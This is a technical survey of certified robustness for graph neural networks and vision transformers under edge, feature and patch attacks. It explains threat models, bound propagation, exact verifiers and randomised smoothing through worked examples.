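# Certified robustness for graph neural networks and for vision transformers under patch attack

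## What a robustness certificate states about graphs and patched images

A robustness certificate is a proof that a machine-learning model's prediction stays the same under every alteration of its input within a stated limit. The limit may allow a few links to be added to or removed from a graph, or any content inside one small square of a photograph. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) gave the first such proofs for graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph or whole graphs. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) gave the first for image classifiers facing an adversarial patch, a pattern an attacker can print and stick onto an object. Both lines of work began with proofs tied to one architecture, then moved in broadly the same way to averaging over random noise and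 later to counting votes over fixed pieces of the input.

### How the models read a graph and an image

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join them, and each node usually has a list of features. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, the edges are citations, and the features record which words a paper contains. In node classification, the model receives one large graph and the classes of a few of its nodes, then predicts the rest. In graph classification, it assigns one label to a whole graph, such as a molecule.

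Most graph neural networks do this by message passing. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, put the existing variants into one form. Each node $v$ holds a vector $h_v$, which starts out as its features. In every round the node adds up the messages from its neighbours into a total $s_v$ and uses that total to update its vector:

$$s_v=\sum_{u\ \text{next to}\ v} M(h_v,h_u,e_{uv}),\qquad h_v^{\text{new}}=U(h_v,s_v)$$

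The model learns the functions $M$ and $U$, which may differ from round to round. The term $e_{uv}$ denotes the features of the edge between $u$ and $v$. After the last round, the model computes a node's class from that node's vector. To classify a whole graph, the model first combines all the node vectors using a readout function that does not depend on their order.

After $k$ rounds, a node's prediction depends only on nodes at most $k$ steps away. An attacker can therefore change a paper's predicted class by altering something nearby in the graph, without altering the paper itself. Proofs are easier because more distant nodes have no influence, but an added edge can bring a distant node within $k$ steps.

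A vision transformer works on a sequence instead. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into squares of side $P$, which gives $N=HW/P^2$ squares. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with $P=16$ yields 196. A learned linear map turns each square into a vector, the token, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the square's position. One extra "class token" joins the sequence. The layers then alternate between self-attention, which mixes information among all tokens, and a small network that processes each token separately. The final state of the class token gives the prediction. (Dosovitskiy and colleagues call the squares "patches"; below, a patch is always the attacker's.)

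Self-attention connects all tokens from the first layer, whereas a convolutional network's receptive field grows layer by layer. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels overlaps between four and nine of the 196 tokens, depending on its alignment with the grid, and those tokens can affect all the others in that first layer. Tokens also help the defender, because a transformer can drop those of a hidden region and classify what remains, as Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) point out in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*.

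### What the attacker may change

Every certificate is relative to a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may change, how much, and when. For edges, Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, write the graph as a list $x$ of zeros and ones, one entry per possible edge. The attacker may add at most $r_a$ edges and delete at most $r_d$:

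$$B_{r_a,r_d}(x)=\{\tilde x:\ \#\{i: x_i=0,\ \tilde x_i=1\}\le r_a,\ \ \#\{i: x_i=1,\ \tilde x_i=0\}\le r_d\}$$

The budget is global, so the attacker may use all of it around one node. The number of possible graphs grows very fast with the budget. Cora-ML, a standard citation benchmark, has 2,810 nodes and about 3.9 million pairs of nodes, so adding two edges can produce nearly eight trillion different graphs.

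For feature changes, Zügner and Günnemann allow at most $Q$ flipped features across the target node's whole neighbourhood and at most $q$ at any single node. In node injection, the attacker adds new nodes without changing the existing nodes and edges. In *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024) allow up to $\rho$ new nodes, each with at most $\tau$ edges and arbitrary features. Creating fake accounts on a social network is roughly this kind of attack.

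All of these can happen before or after training. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters only the test-time inputs to a model already trained on clean data. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data, which changes the parameters the model learns. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, set separate budgets for the number of flipped training labels and the number of inserted or deleted edges. A proof of robustness to evasion treats the parameters as fixed, so it does not cover poisoning, even if the attacker changes the same number of edges.

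For patches the usual threat model is an evasion attack with one square region. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, describe the region by a grid $r$ that is 0 inside the square and 1 elsewhere. With $\mathcal{R}$ as the set of all positions of the square, the attacker can turn the image $x$ into any member of

$$A_{\mathcal R}(x)=\{\,r\odot x+(1-r)\odot x' :\ r\in\mathcal R,\ x' \text{ any image}\,\}$$

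where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Outside the square the image is untouched, and inside it the attacker has a free hand. The attacker also knows the model and the defence in full, while the defender knows only an upper limit on the patch's size. *CertMask* (2025) uses what have become the common sizes: 1%, 2% and 3% of the pixels for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and 0.4% and 2.4% for the tiny images of CIFAR-10. A guarantee for a square also holds for any other shape that fits inside it, as Chiang and colleagues note.

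A 32 × 32 pixel patch has 193 × 193, or 37,249, possible positions in a 224 × 224 pixel image. A computer can check all of these positions, but not everything the patch might contain. Patch certificates therefore tend to enumerate the positions and reason about the contents without listing them.

### Why tests against known attacks were not enough

Before certificates, researchers judged a defence by attacking it and reporting the remaining accuracy, which depends on the attack as much as on the defence. Chiang and colleagues re-examined two patch defences for ImageNet classifiers. One, local gradient smoothing, dims pixels where brightness changes abruptly, since adversarial patches tend to have many sharp edges. Under an attack designed without regard to the smoothing, the classifier kept 78% accuracy with a patch of 42 by 42 pixels. When Chiang and colleagues included the smoothing step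 in the attacker's optimisation, accuracy fell to 14%, and to 3% with a patch of 60 by 60. The other defence, digital watermarking, masks regions to which the model's output is unusually sensitive. Its accuracy fell from 56% to 13% with the smaller patch and from 45% to 5% with the larger. These attacks could place the patch only in the corners of the image, so they were weaker than the threat model above allows.

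The same thing later happened with graphs, on a larger scale. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) sorted 49 published defences into categories and picked seven, mostly the most cited of their kind, before running any experiments. For each they designed an adaptive attack, one that exploits full knowledge of the defence. Under these attacks, robustness summarised over a range of edge budgets was on average 40% lower than under the usual non-adaptive attacks. Almost half of the defences did worse than an ordinary undefended graph network. Building a first working attack took about half an hour for one defence and three days for another. The study left out defences based on robust training, so its results do not show that every approach fails.

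*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks substantially bypass existing defences for models that locate objects in images, but that one defence, PAD, remained largely unaffected. PAD may be sound, or nobody may yet have found an attack that defeats it. Testing alone cannot determine which is true, and certificates are meant to fill that gap.

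### What counts as a certificate

Write $f(x)$ for the predicted label and $B(x)$ for the set of inputs that the attacker can reach from $x$. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, define a certificate as a yes-or-no function with the property

$$\mathrm{cert}(x)=1\ \Rightarrow\ f(\tilde x)=f(x)\ \text{ for every } \tilde x\in B(x)$$

A sound certificate never covers an input whose prediction the attacker can flip. A complete certificate also covers every input whose prediction the attacker cannot flip. Most certificates are incomplete, so if one does not cover an input, the prediction may be vulnerable, or the proof may just be too loose.

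Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, explain the difference through the margin, which is the model's score for the right class minus its score for a rival class. If the smallest margin anywhere in $B(x)$ is positive for every rival, no allowed alteration can change the prediction. Finding that minimum exactly gives a complete answer, but for ordinary neural networks the problem is NP-complete, and known exact methods do not scale to common network sizes. Computing a lower bound on the minimum takes much less computation. If the bound is positive, the minimum is too, so the method is still sound, but it is no longer complete. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, however, obtained exact answers under many threat models for a restricted class of graph models. Zügner and Günnemann left fewer nodes undecided by also finding a harmful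 alteration for some of those they could not certify.

Some certificates rely on random sampling, so they are sound only with high probability. If an input is vulnerable, the procedure withholds the certificate with a probability of, say, 99.9%.

The certified radius is the largest perturbation size for which the proof holds on a given input. It is a patch size for images and a number of edge changes for graphs. When edge additions and deletions have separate budgets, the radius is instead a set of pairs $(r_a,r_d)$ with no single largest member.

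### Counting the two accuracies

Two numbers summarise a defended model's performance on a labelled test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the model classifies correctly. *MRCert* (2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of those inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the certificate also holds. Suppose a citation network has ten labelled test papers in classes A and B, and the attacker may only add edges.

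| Paper | True class | Predicted class | Certified radius (added edges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 3 |
| 2 | A | A | 2 |
| 3 | A | A | 1 |
| 4 | A | A | 0 |
| 5 | A | B | 2 |
| 6 | B | B | 3 |
| 7 | B | B | 2 |
| 8 | B | B | 1 |
| 9 | B | B | 0 |
| 10 | B | A | 0 |

The model classifies eight of the ten papers correctly, so clean accuracy is 80%. At a radius of one edge, the certificate holds for seven papers, but the model misclassifies one of them, paper 5, so certified accuracy is 60%. It falls to 40% at two edges and 20% at three. Certified accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because it counts only papers the model classifies correctly.

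Because the certificate is incomplete, it can leave the true accuracy undetermined. For example, the predictions for papers 4 and 9 are both correct, but neither is certified against a change to even one edge. Suppose an attack finds a single edge that changes the prediction for paper 4 but finds none for paper 9. The true accuracy under the worst single-edge change is then either 60%, the lower bound from the certificates, or 70%, the upper bound from the attack, depending on whether the attack missed an edge that would change the prediction for paper 9.

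Counting certified nodes one by one adds some further pessimism on graphs, because it allows the attacker a different altered graph for each node, whereas a real attacker has to choose one. Lai and colleagues instead use a collective certificate, which bounds how many predictions a single altered graph can flip.

Clean accuracy is a poor guide to certified accuracy. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports results for two traffic-sign classifiers defended by *PatchCleanser*, which masks parts of the image in two rounds. *PatchCleanser* initially certified 1.7% and 4.8% of test images. After the classifiers were trained to handle masked images, it certified 53.5% and 60.0%, while clean accuracy with the defence fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

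### Stable, correct, or both on a test set

The certificate for Paper 5 in the table proves that adding any two edges cannot change the model's prediction. That prediction is wrong, so the certificate also guarantees that it stays wrong under those changes. The proof does not use the true label, so it cannot show that the prediction is correct.

The share of predictions that are certified can be much larger than the share that are both certified and correct. In an ImageNet experiment by Zargarbashi and colleagues, which considered small changes spread over the whole image rather than patches, a standard method based on random noise certified 70.06% of images, but only 56.08% were both certified and correctly classified. About one certified image in five had the wrong label. Published definitions do not always distinguish the two shares. *CertMask* describes its "certified robust accuracy"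 as the fraction of images with verified "prediction invariance", which taken literally measures only stability. For graphs, *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) measures collective robustness by the smallest share of nodes whose label stays unchanged. Such shares are not comparable with a certified accuracy from another paper.

Certified accuracy is measured on a labelled test set. Xiang and colleagues reached 62.1% on ImageNet against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, meaning that no patch of that size can make the defended model answer wrongly on that share of the test images. If new images resemble the test set, about the same share should be safe, but the figure does not identify which ones. Their certification procedure needs the true label, which a deployed system does not have, and they write that they "do not aim to guarantee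 robustness/correctness for individual images in the wild".

A certificate of stability doesn't require the correct label, so a system can in principle run one on each input it receives. An attacker may already have altered that input, however, so the certificate must cover the clean original. Zargarbashi and colleagues certify over the inverse set, which contains every clean input from which the attacker could have produced the received one. For a patch, the inverse set has the same form as the set of possible attacked inputs, since undoing the attack means changing the same square again. For edges, the budgets for additions and deletions are swapped. If the attacker may have added up to five edges and deleted none, the certificate on the received graph must cover up to five deletions. An input that passes has the label that the model would have given to the clean original, whether or not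 that label was right.

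## Certificates computed from a model's own weights, from 2019

The earliest certificates are computed from a trained network's weights. The calculation tracks a range of possible inputs through the network layer by layer to compute a lower bound on the margin between the predicted class and the other classes. Keeping that bound tight enough to prove anything is difficult.

### Following a range through one neuron

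Interval bound propagation is the simplest version. It keeps a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. Take a neuron that computes $z=b+\sum_i w_i x_i$ from inputs that lie between $\underline x_i$ and $\overline x_i$. The upper limit uses the highest value of each input with a positive weight and the lowest value of each input with a negative weight:

$$\overline z=b+\sum_{w_i>0}w_i\,\overline x_i+\sum_{w_i<0}w_i\,\underline x_i$$

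The lower limit does the reverse.

Suppose a patch covers two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose brightness the attacker can set anywhere from 0 to 1. A third pixel, $x_3=0.5$, lies outside the patch. A neuron computes $z_1=2x_1-3x_2+4x_3-1$. Its highest value is 3, at $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, and its lowest is −2, at $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$. The activation function, a ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so the neuron's output $h_1$ lies between 0 and 3. These limits are exact, because the attacker can reach both.

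Interval propagation loses precision in the next layer. Suppose another neuron computes $z_2=2x_1-3x_2+4x_3$ from the same pixels. It ranges from −1 to 4, so its output $h_2$ lies between 0 and 4. If the margin is $h_2-h_1+1$, interval propagation pairs the lowest $h_2$ with the highest $h_1$ and gets a lower bound of $0-3+1=-2$, which is too low to certify the prediction. No patch can produce that pair, because $h_2$ is 4 when $h_1$ is 3. Since $z_2$ always exceeds $z_1$ by 1, $h_2$ never falls below $h_1$, so the true minimum of the margin is 1 and the prediction is safe.

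Each further layer again treats its inputs as independent, and it starts from ranges that are already too wide. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, measured how much the ranges widen in three-layer graph networks when an attacker may delete one edge. On the citation network Cora, with neighbours' vectors summed, the average gap between a neuron's lower and upper limits was 0.58 in the first layer, 7.46 in the second and 91.94 in the third. On Yelp, a graph of online reviews, it went from 1.80 to 711.55. Some of that growth is real, since layers can amplify a genuine change, but a gap of that size can easily exceed the margin.

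### Changed features in a graph convolutional network

Zügner and Günnemann wanted tighter bounds for graph convolutional networks, a common type of message-passing network. One layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\hat A\,H^{(l)}W^{(l)}+b^{(l)}\big)$$

where each row of $H^{(l)}$ is a node's vector, $W^{(l)}$ and $b^{(l)}$ are trained weights, and $\hat A$ records how strongly each node's vector counts towards its neighbours' sums. Their attacker changes only node features, so $\hat A$ stays constant and the ReLU is the only step that is not linear. They also cut the network down to the target node's neighbourhood.

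They first find limits $R$ and $S$ on the value $z$ that enters each ReLU. The input features are zeros and ones, so flipping one shifts a neuron in the first hidden layer by a known amount. They list the $q$ most damaging flips at each neighbour and add up the $Q$ largest shifts on the combined list, which gives the tightest possible limits for that layer. For later layers they use interval propagation.

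If $R$ and $S$ have the same sign, the ReLU is linear over the whole range and needs no approximation. Otherwise they replace it with a triangle, the convex relaxation that earlier work had used for ordinary networks:

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le \frac{S\,(z-R)}{S-R}$$

The output $h$ may take any value inside the triangle, including values the real network would never produce. The minimum margin over this larger set is therefore a lower bound on the true minimum. In the example above, the triangle keeps $h_1$ and $h_2$ tied to the same two pixels, which raises the lower bound on the margin from −2 to 0.4. This is below the true minimum of 1, but it certifies the prediction because it is positive.

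With the triangles in place and features allowed to take fractional values, finding the minimum becomes a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Zügner and Günnemann prove that this program always has an optimal solution in which every feature is 0 or 1, so allowing fractions does not change the minimum, and the certificate is incomplete only because of the triangles.

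Solving a linear program for every node would be slow, so they use its dual, a companion maximisation problem. Every feasible point of the dual gives a valid lower bound on the margin, even if it is far from optimal. A single well-chosen point is often enough, and computing the bound for all classes takes about as much computation as running the reduced network once per class. The dual solution also shows which features look most harmful to change, and they prove some nodes vulnerable by flipping those features in the real network.

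Zügner and Günnemann's experiments allowed changes to 1% of the features at any one node, or about 29 words per paper in Cora-ML, and varied the limit on total changes. In networks trained the usual way, the method could certify only a few nodes. The dual bound is differentiable, so it can also be used in the training loss. They added a penalty whenever a node's guaranteed margin fell below a target, and set a lower target for unlabelled nodes because the model's own predictions for them may be wrong. This raised the share of certified nodes up to fourfold, with little loss of accuracy.

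*Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation*, published in a journal in 2026, addresses the same threat model using polyhedra abstract interpretation. A polyhedron is a region bounded by linear inequalities, so it can capture relationships between neurons' values, which separate intervals cannot. On three node-classification datasets, the paper reports tighter bounds and shorter running times than existing certificates for graph convolutional networks. Its bounds can also be used in training. The method remains sound but incomplete.

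### Changed edges and a random walk

Edges are harder to certify this way. If the attacker can alter $\hat A$, it is no longer a constant, and every layer multiplies unknown edges by unknown node vectors. Bojchevski and Günnemann avoided the problem by choosing a model that uses the edges only once. A small neural network first scores each node for each class from that node's features alone. The model then averages these scores over the graph with weights from personalised PageRank, a measure of how often a random walker visits each node. The walker starts at the target node $t$. At each step it follows a random edge with probability $\alpha$ (0.85 in their experiments) and otherwise jumps back to $t$. With $\pi_G(t)$ as the list of visit frequencies in graph $G$, and $H_y$ and $H_c$ as the nodes' scores for the predicted class $y$ and a rival $c$, the margin is

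$$m_{y,c}(t)=\pi_G(t)^{\top}(H_y-H_c)$$

Changing edges cannot change the scores. All the attacker can do is steer the walker towards nodes that favour the rival class.

The search for the worst graph then becomes a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. The choice at each node is its set of outgoing edges, and each visit earns a reward. Bojchevski and Günnemann solve it by policy iteration. They compute the walker's expected reward from every node in the current graph, then flip the edges at each node $v$ that would help the attacker most, up to that node's budget $b_v$. They repeat both steps until nothing changes. The result is the true worst case, so every node is either provably robust or provably vulnerable. The best edits do not depend on where the walker starts, so one run for each pair of classes covers every node. With 10,000 editable edges, the algorithm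 finished in seconds after only a few iterations.

The exact method works only if each node has its own budget. An overall budget links the choices at different nodes and makes the problem NP-hard. For that case, Bojchevski and Günnemann write the problem with quadratic constraints and relax those constraints to linear ones. This gives a lower bound on the margin, so the certificate is again incomplete.

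The experiments covered three citation networks of 2,995 to 19,717 nodes. A set of edges stayed fixed so that every node could always reach every other. Nodes whose neighbours mostly shared their class were more robust, and far more nodes were robust to deletions alone than to deletions and additions together. Lowering $\alpha$, which keeps the walker closer to its starting node, made more nodes robust and reduced accuracy by at most 0.5%. Training on the worst-case margin raised the share of certified nodes by around 13%. On the Citeseer network it also improved the F1 score, a measure of predictive accuracy, from 0.70 to 0.72 or 0.73, depending on the loss.

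This approach requires the margin to be linear in PageRank, which is not true of message-passing networks in general. Randomised smoothing, covered in the next section, avoids this restriction by treating the model as a black box.

### Every position of a patch

For images, Chiang and colleagues used plain interval propagation. Once the position of the patch is fixed, each pixel inside it gets the interval from 0 to 1, and each pixel outside keeps its actual value. Propagating these intervals gives a lower bound on the margin for that position. The attacker chooses the position, so the certificate needs the minimum over all of them:

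$$\underline m_y=\min_{\ell\in L}\ \underline m_y(\ell)$$

where $L$ is the set of positions and $y$ a rival class. A 5 × 5 patch has 28 × 28, or 784, positions in a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image. Checking each test image 784 times is affordable.

Intervals passed through an ordinary network are usually too wide to certify anything, so Chiang and colleagues train the network on the bound, which favours weights that keep the intervals narrow. Doing this in full takes 784 interval passes for every training image in every round. To reduce the computation, they tried sampling a few patch positions at random and using a second network to predict the worst positions. Neither method weakens the final guarantee, because certification still checks every position.

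The table gives their results for 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10. The first three rows are averages over three small networks.

| Positions used in training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 784 | 33.5% | 22.0% | 45.8 |
| 10 at random | 38.8% | 18.6% | 0.8 |
| 10 predicted to be worst | 37.9% | 18.8% | 3.7 |
| 20 at random, larger network | 47.8% | 30.3% | 15.4 |

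Training on every position gave the best certified accuracy for a given network, but sampling positions saved enough time to train a larger network, which had even higher certified accuracy. Training that larger network on all positions would have taken about 360 hours.

The last row is the method's best result, and it also shows the method's limit. The same architecture reaches about 89% clean accuracy with ordinary training, so training for the certificate lowered accuracy on unattacked images by some 41 percentage points, and fewer than a third of images were certified. Loose bounds at test time explain only part of this. For smaller networks with 33.9% clean accuracy, the certificate covered 24.9% of images, and 29.1% of a sample of 400 withstood an actual attack, so the true robust accuracy was probably not much above the certified figure. Most of the loss came from restricting training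 to networks that interval bounds can handle.

On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, the method certified 91.6% of test images against a 2 × 2 patch and about 60% against a 5 × 5 patch. Chiang and colleagues thought it unlikely to scale to ImageNet, whose larger photographs have far more patch positions to check. Within months, *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) certified 57.6% on the same CIFAR-10 task, with 83.8% clean accuracy. Its method classifies the image from one visible strip at a time and takes a vote, instead of bounding neuron values.

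### Exact answers for message-passing networks

Research on graphs also went in the opposite direction, towards complete verification of general message-passing networks. The usual tool is mixed-integer programming, where some variables must be whole numbers. Each editable edge gets a variable that is 0 or 1, and each undecided ReLU in effect gets another that records whether it is on or off. Once these are fixed, the remaining constraints are linear or close to it. A solver then searches for an allowed graph that changes the prediction. If it proves that none exists, the node is robust. In the two-neuron example, splitting the problem into on and off cases gives the true minimum margin of 1.

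The drawback of these certificates is the search they require. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) shows that robustness verification is NP-complete even for a single fixed network. The table lists what three recent verifiers handled in published tests. The aggregation function is the rule that combines the neighbours' vectors.

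| Verifier | Aggregation | Layers | Datasets | Edge budgets | Limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIP-MPNN | sum | 3 | Cora, CiteSeer, MUTAG, ENZYMES | 1 to 50 | 300 s |
| GNNev | sum, max, mean | 3 | Cora, CiteSeer, Amazon, Yelp, MUTAG, ENZYMES | 1 to 50 | 300 s |
| RobLight | sum, max, mean | 4 | Cora, CiteSeer, Cornell, Texas, Wisconsin, MUTAG, ENZYMES | 1 to 10 for nodes, 1 to 5 for graphs | 300 s for nodes, 600 s for graphs |

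Hojny, Zhang and colleagues published SCIP-MPNN in 2024. Its row in the table shows how Liu and colleagues tested it. As tested, SCIP-MPNN checks only whether the predicted class stays ahead of one preselected rival. With more than two classes, this is weaker than a certificate because another class could still overtake the predicted one.

GNNev, by Liu and colleagues, compares the predicted class with every other class and also handles changed features. It starts with a problem that contains only the last layer and limits on that layer's inputs. If this loose version rules out an attack, the node is robust and GNNev can skip the earlier layers. Otherwise, it adds one more layer and checks again. This saves work because a node's neighbourhood usually grows quickly with each layer.

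The comparison with SCIP-MPNN used the weaker one-rival question and allowed only deletions. GNNev settled all 2,708 nodes of Cora at every budget, in 5 to 8 seconds on average. Whole graphs were harder, although the protein graphs in ENZYMES average only 33 nodes. GNNev settled all 600 at a budget of one deletion, 152 at five and 544 at fifty. The middle budget was probably hardest because a small budget leaves few graphs to rule out, while a large one makes an attack easy to find.

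Lu and colleagues replaced the general-purpose solver with RobLight, a tool that marks each editable edge as present, absent or unknown and applies two quick tests. One runs the network on the graph closest to the original and checks whether the prediction has changed. The other propagates intervals and checks whether any change is still possible. If neither test is conclusive, RobLight picks an unknown edge and repeats the tests with that edge present and with it absent. In the worst case the number of steps doubles with every editable edge, but the tests usually end the search early. RobLight also multiplies each neighbour's vector by the weights before adding the vectors up. Each edge is then present or absent for all entries of a vector at once, which removes some of the impossible combinations that make intervals loose.

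On four-layer networks with sum aggregation, RobLight solved 10,826 of 10,832 Cora tasks in 0.22 seconds on average. GNNev solved 8,122, and those took 23 seconds on average. Both tools had to rule out every other class, and the attacker could only delete edges.

### What exactness buys, and for which attacker

An exact verifier that finishes in time returns either a proof or a working attack. On Amazon, a fraud-detection dataset, Liu and colleagues let the attacker change only the length of a user's name, to any value from 1 to 10. GNNev found successful attacks on 29.1% of the tested nodes in a network with mean aggregation. They also found mean aggregation less robust than sum or max on several datasets. With incomplete certificates, such a difference might only reflect looser bounds for one of the aggregation functions.

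An exact method also gives the true radius instead of a lower bound. For the sum-aggregation network on Cora, RobLight found that 580 of the 2,708 nodes could each have their prediction flipped by a single deletion. It classed 1,447 as robust outright and timed out on 17. The rest had radii between one and seven deletions. According to Lu and colleagues, no earlier tool could compute these radii exactly.

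Such answers can be wrong if the software has bugs. SCIP-MPNN can also run on a commercial solver, Gurobi, but that version has a known bug that can make it report a solvable problem as unsolvable. In verification, this would certify a vulnerable node as robust. Lu and colleagues left that version out of their comparison, while Liu and colleagues used it because it was faster. Liu and colleagues also point out that mixed-integer solvers, unlike RobLight, can produce a proof that a separate program can check.

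The proofs can also concern small neighbourhoods even when the dataset is large. Amazon has 11,944 nodes and Yelp has 45,954, but Liu and colleagues tested 1,000 from each, all correctly classified and all with between 2 and 200 nodes within three steps.

The list of edges the attacker may change matters most. The node-classification results above are all for deletions, and Cora has only about two incoming edges per node. When Liu and colleagues tested additions in the four large graphs, they put one randomly chosen missing edge per node on the list. For Cora, that is 2,708 of about 7.3 million possible additions. The answers are exact for those edges, but an attacker who can add others may still succeed.

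## Randomised smoothing comes to graphs, 2019 to 2021

Randomised smoothing replaces a model with the majority vote of its predictions on randomly altered copies of the input. The certificate depends only on the noise and on how the vote splits, so it works for networks of any size and design. The method began with photographs. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the strongest guarantee that a vote under Gaussian noise allows. Graphs needed a different kind of noise, because an edge is either present or absent.

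### The vote over noisy copies

The starting point is a base classifier $f$, an ordinary trained model. The smoothed classifier $g$ adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel and returns the class that $f$ gives most often:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The winning class $A$ receives a share $p_A$ of the vote, and the runner-up $B$ receives $p_B$. An attacker who adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies from $x$ to $x+\delta$. If the shift is small compared with $\sigma$, the two clouds largely overlap and most noisy images are about as likely after the attack as before, so the vote changes little even if $f$ is erratic on individual images.

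The guarantee holds however $f$ was trained, but it is useful only if $f$ classifies noisy images well. Standard training doesn't include noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues add the same noise to the training images.

### The worst classifier that fits the vote

The certificate uses only the vote shares on the clean input. It must therefore hold for every classifier with those shares, including the one that does worst on the attacked input. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, identifies that classifier. For each noisy image $z$, take the ratio

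$$\Lambda(z)=\frac{\text{probability of } z \text{ as a noisy copy of } x}{\text{probability of } z \text{ as a noisy copy of } x+\delta}$$

The worst classifier outputs $A$ on the images with the highest ratios, down to a cutoff $t$ where their total probability on the clean input reaches $p_A$. Any other classifier with the same $p_A$ replaces some of these images with images below the cutoff that have the same total clean probability. Each unit of clean probability comes with at most $1/t$ units of attacked probability above the cutoff and at least $1/t$ below it, so the replacement cannot lower $A$'s probability on the attacked input.

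With Gaussian noise the ratio is

$$\Lambda(z)=\exp\!\left(\frac{\|\delta\|^2-2\,\delta^{\top}(z-x)}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

It depends only on how far $z$ lies from $x$ in the direction of $\delta$. The worst classifier thus has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$ and answers $A$ on the side away from the attack. Let $\Phi(t)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. On the clean input, $A$ has a share of $p_A$, so the boundary lies at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. The attack moves the cloud a distance $\|\delta\|$ in that direction, which leaves $A$ with a share of at least

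$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

By the same reasoning, the runner-up's share can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\|\delta\|/\sigma)$. Class $A$ still wins if its lower limit exceeds this upper limit, which is true whenever

$$\|\delta\|<R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

For example, with $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the certified radius $R$ is 0.64. The radius is a Euclidean length on pixel values from 0 to 1. A perturbation of length 1 could turn one black pixel white, or change 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness steps each. A radius of this size is too small to cover patch attacks. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels that changes each of its 3,072 colour values by half the range has a length of about 28.

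Cohen and colleagues also prove that the formula cannot be improved without further knowledge of $f$, because for any perturbation longer than $R$, the majority vote would change for some base classifier with the same vote shares. Earlier work had proved smaller radii for the same noise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5 with 67% clean accuracy, and 12% at a radius of 3 with 44% clean accuracy. No other kind of certificate had yet worked on full-size ImageNet images.

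### Why Gaussian noise does not suit edges

A graph's edges form a list of zeros and ones. Gaussian noise turns them into numbers such as 0.3 or −0.4, which do not correspond to any citation or friendship. The noise also gives nearly every pair of nodes a non-zero entry, so Cora-ML would go from 7,981 edges to about 3.9 million weighted ones.

The noise would also have to be large. Adding or removing one edge changes one entry by 1, so the certified radius must exceed 1. With $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, this requires $\sigma$ of at least 0.78, when an edge and no edge differ by only 1. Rounding the noisy entries back to 0 or 1 would restore a proper graph, but would flip about 26% of the entries at random.

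It is simpler to flip entries directly, as Wang, Jia and colleagues (2021) do in *Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation*. Their noise keeps each entry with probability $\beta$ and flips it with probability $1-\beta$, whether or not the edge exists. The Neyman–Pearson argument carries over, with sums in place of integrals. If a noisy graph $z$ differs from the clean graph in $w$ entries and from the attacked graph in $v$ entries, its ratio is

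$$\Lambda(z)=\left(\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\right)^{v-w}$$

The ratio takes only a limited number of values, so the noisy graphs fall into regions of equal ratio. The certificate adds these regions in order, from the highest ratio down, until their total clean probability reaches $p_A$, usually using only part of the last one. It then adds up their probability under the attacked graph.

The certificate holds for a single changed edge when $\beta=0.7$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$. A noisy copy shows the clean state of that edge with probability 0.7 on the clean graph and 0.3 on the attacked graph. The worst-case classifier answers $A$ on all of these copies, which accounts for 0.7 of $p_A$. The remaining 0.2 comes from copies that show the edge's attacked state. Those copies are 7/3 times as likely on the attacked graph, so $A$ keeps $0.3+0.2\times 7/3\approx 0.77$ of the vote there, which is more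 than half.

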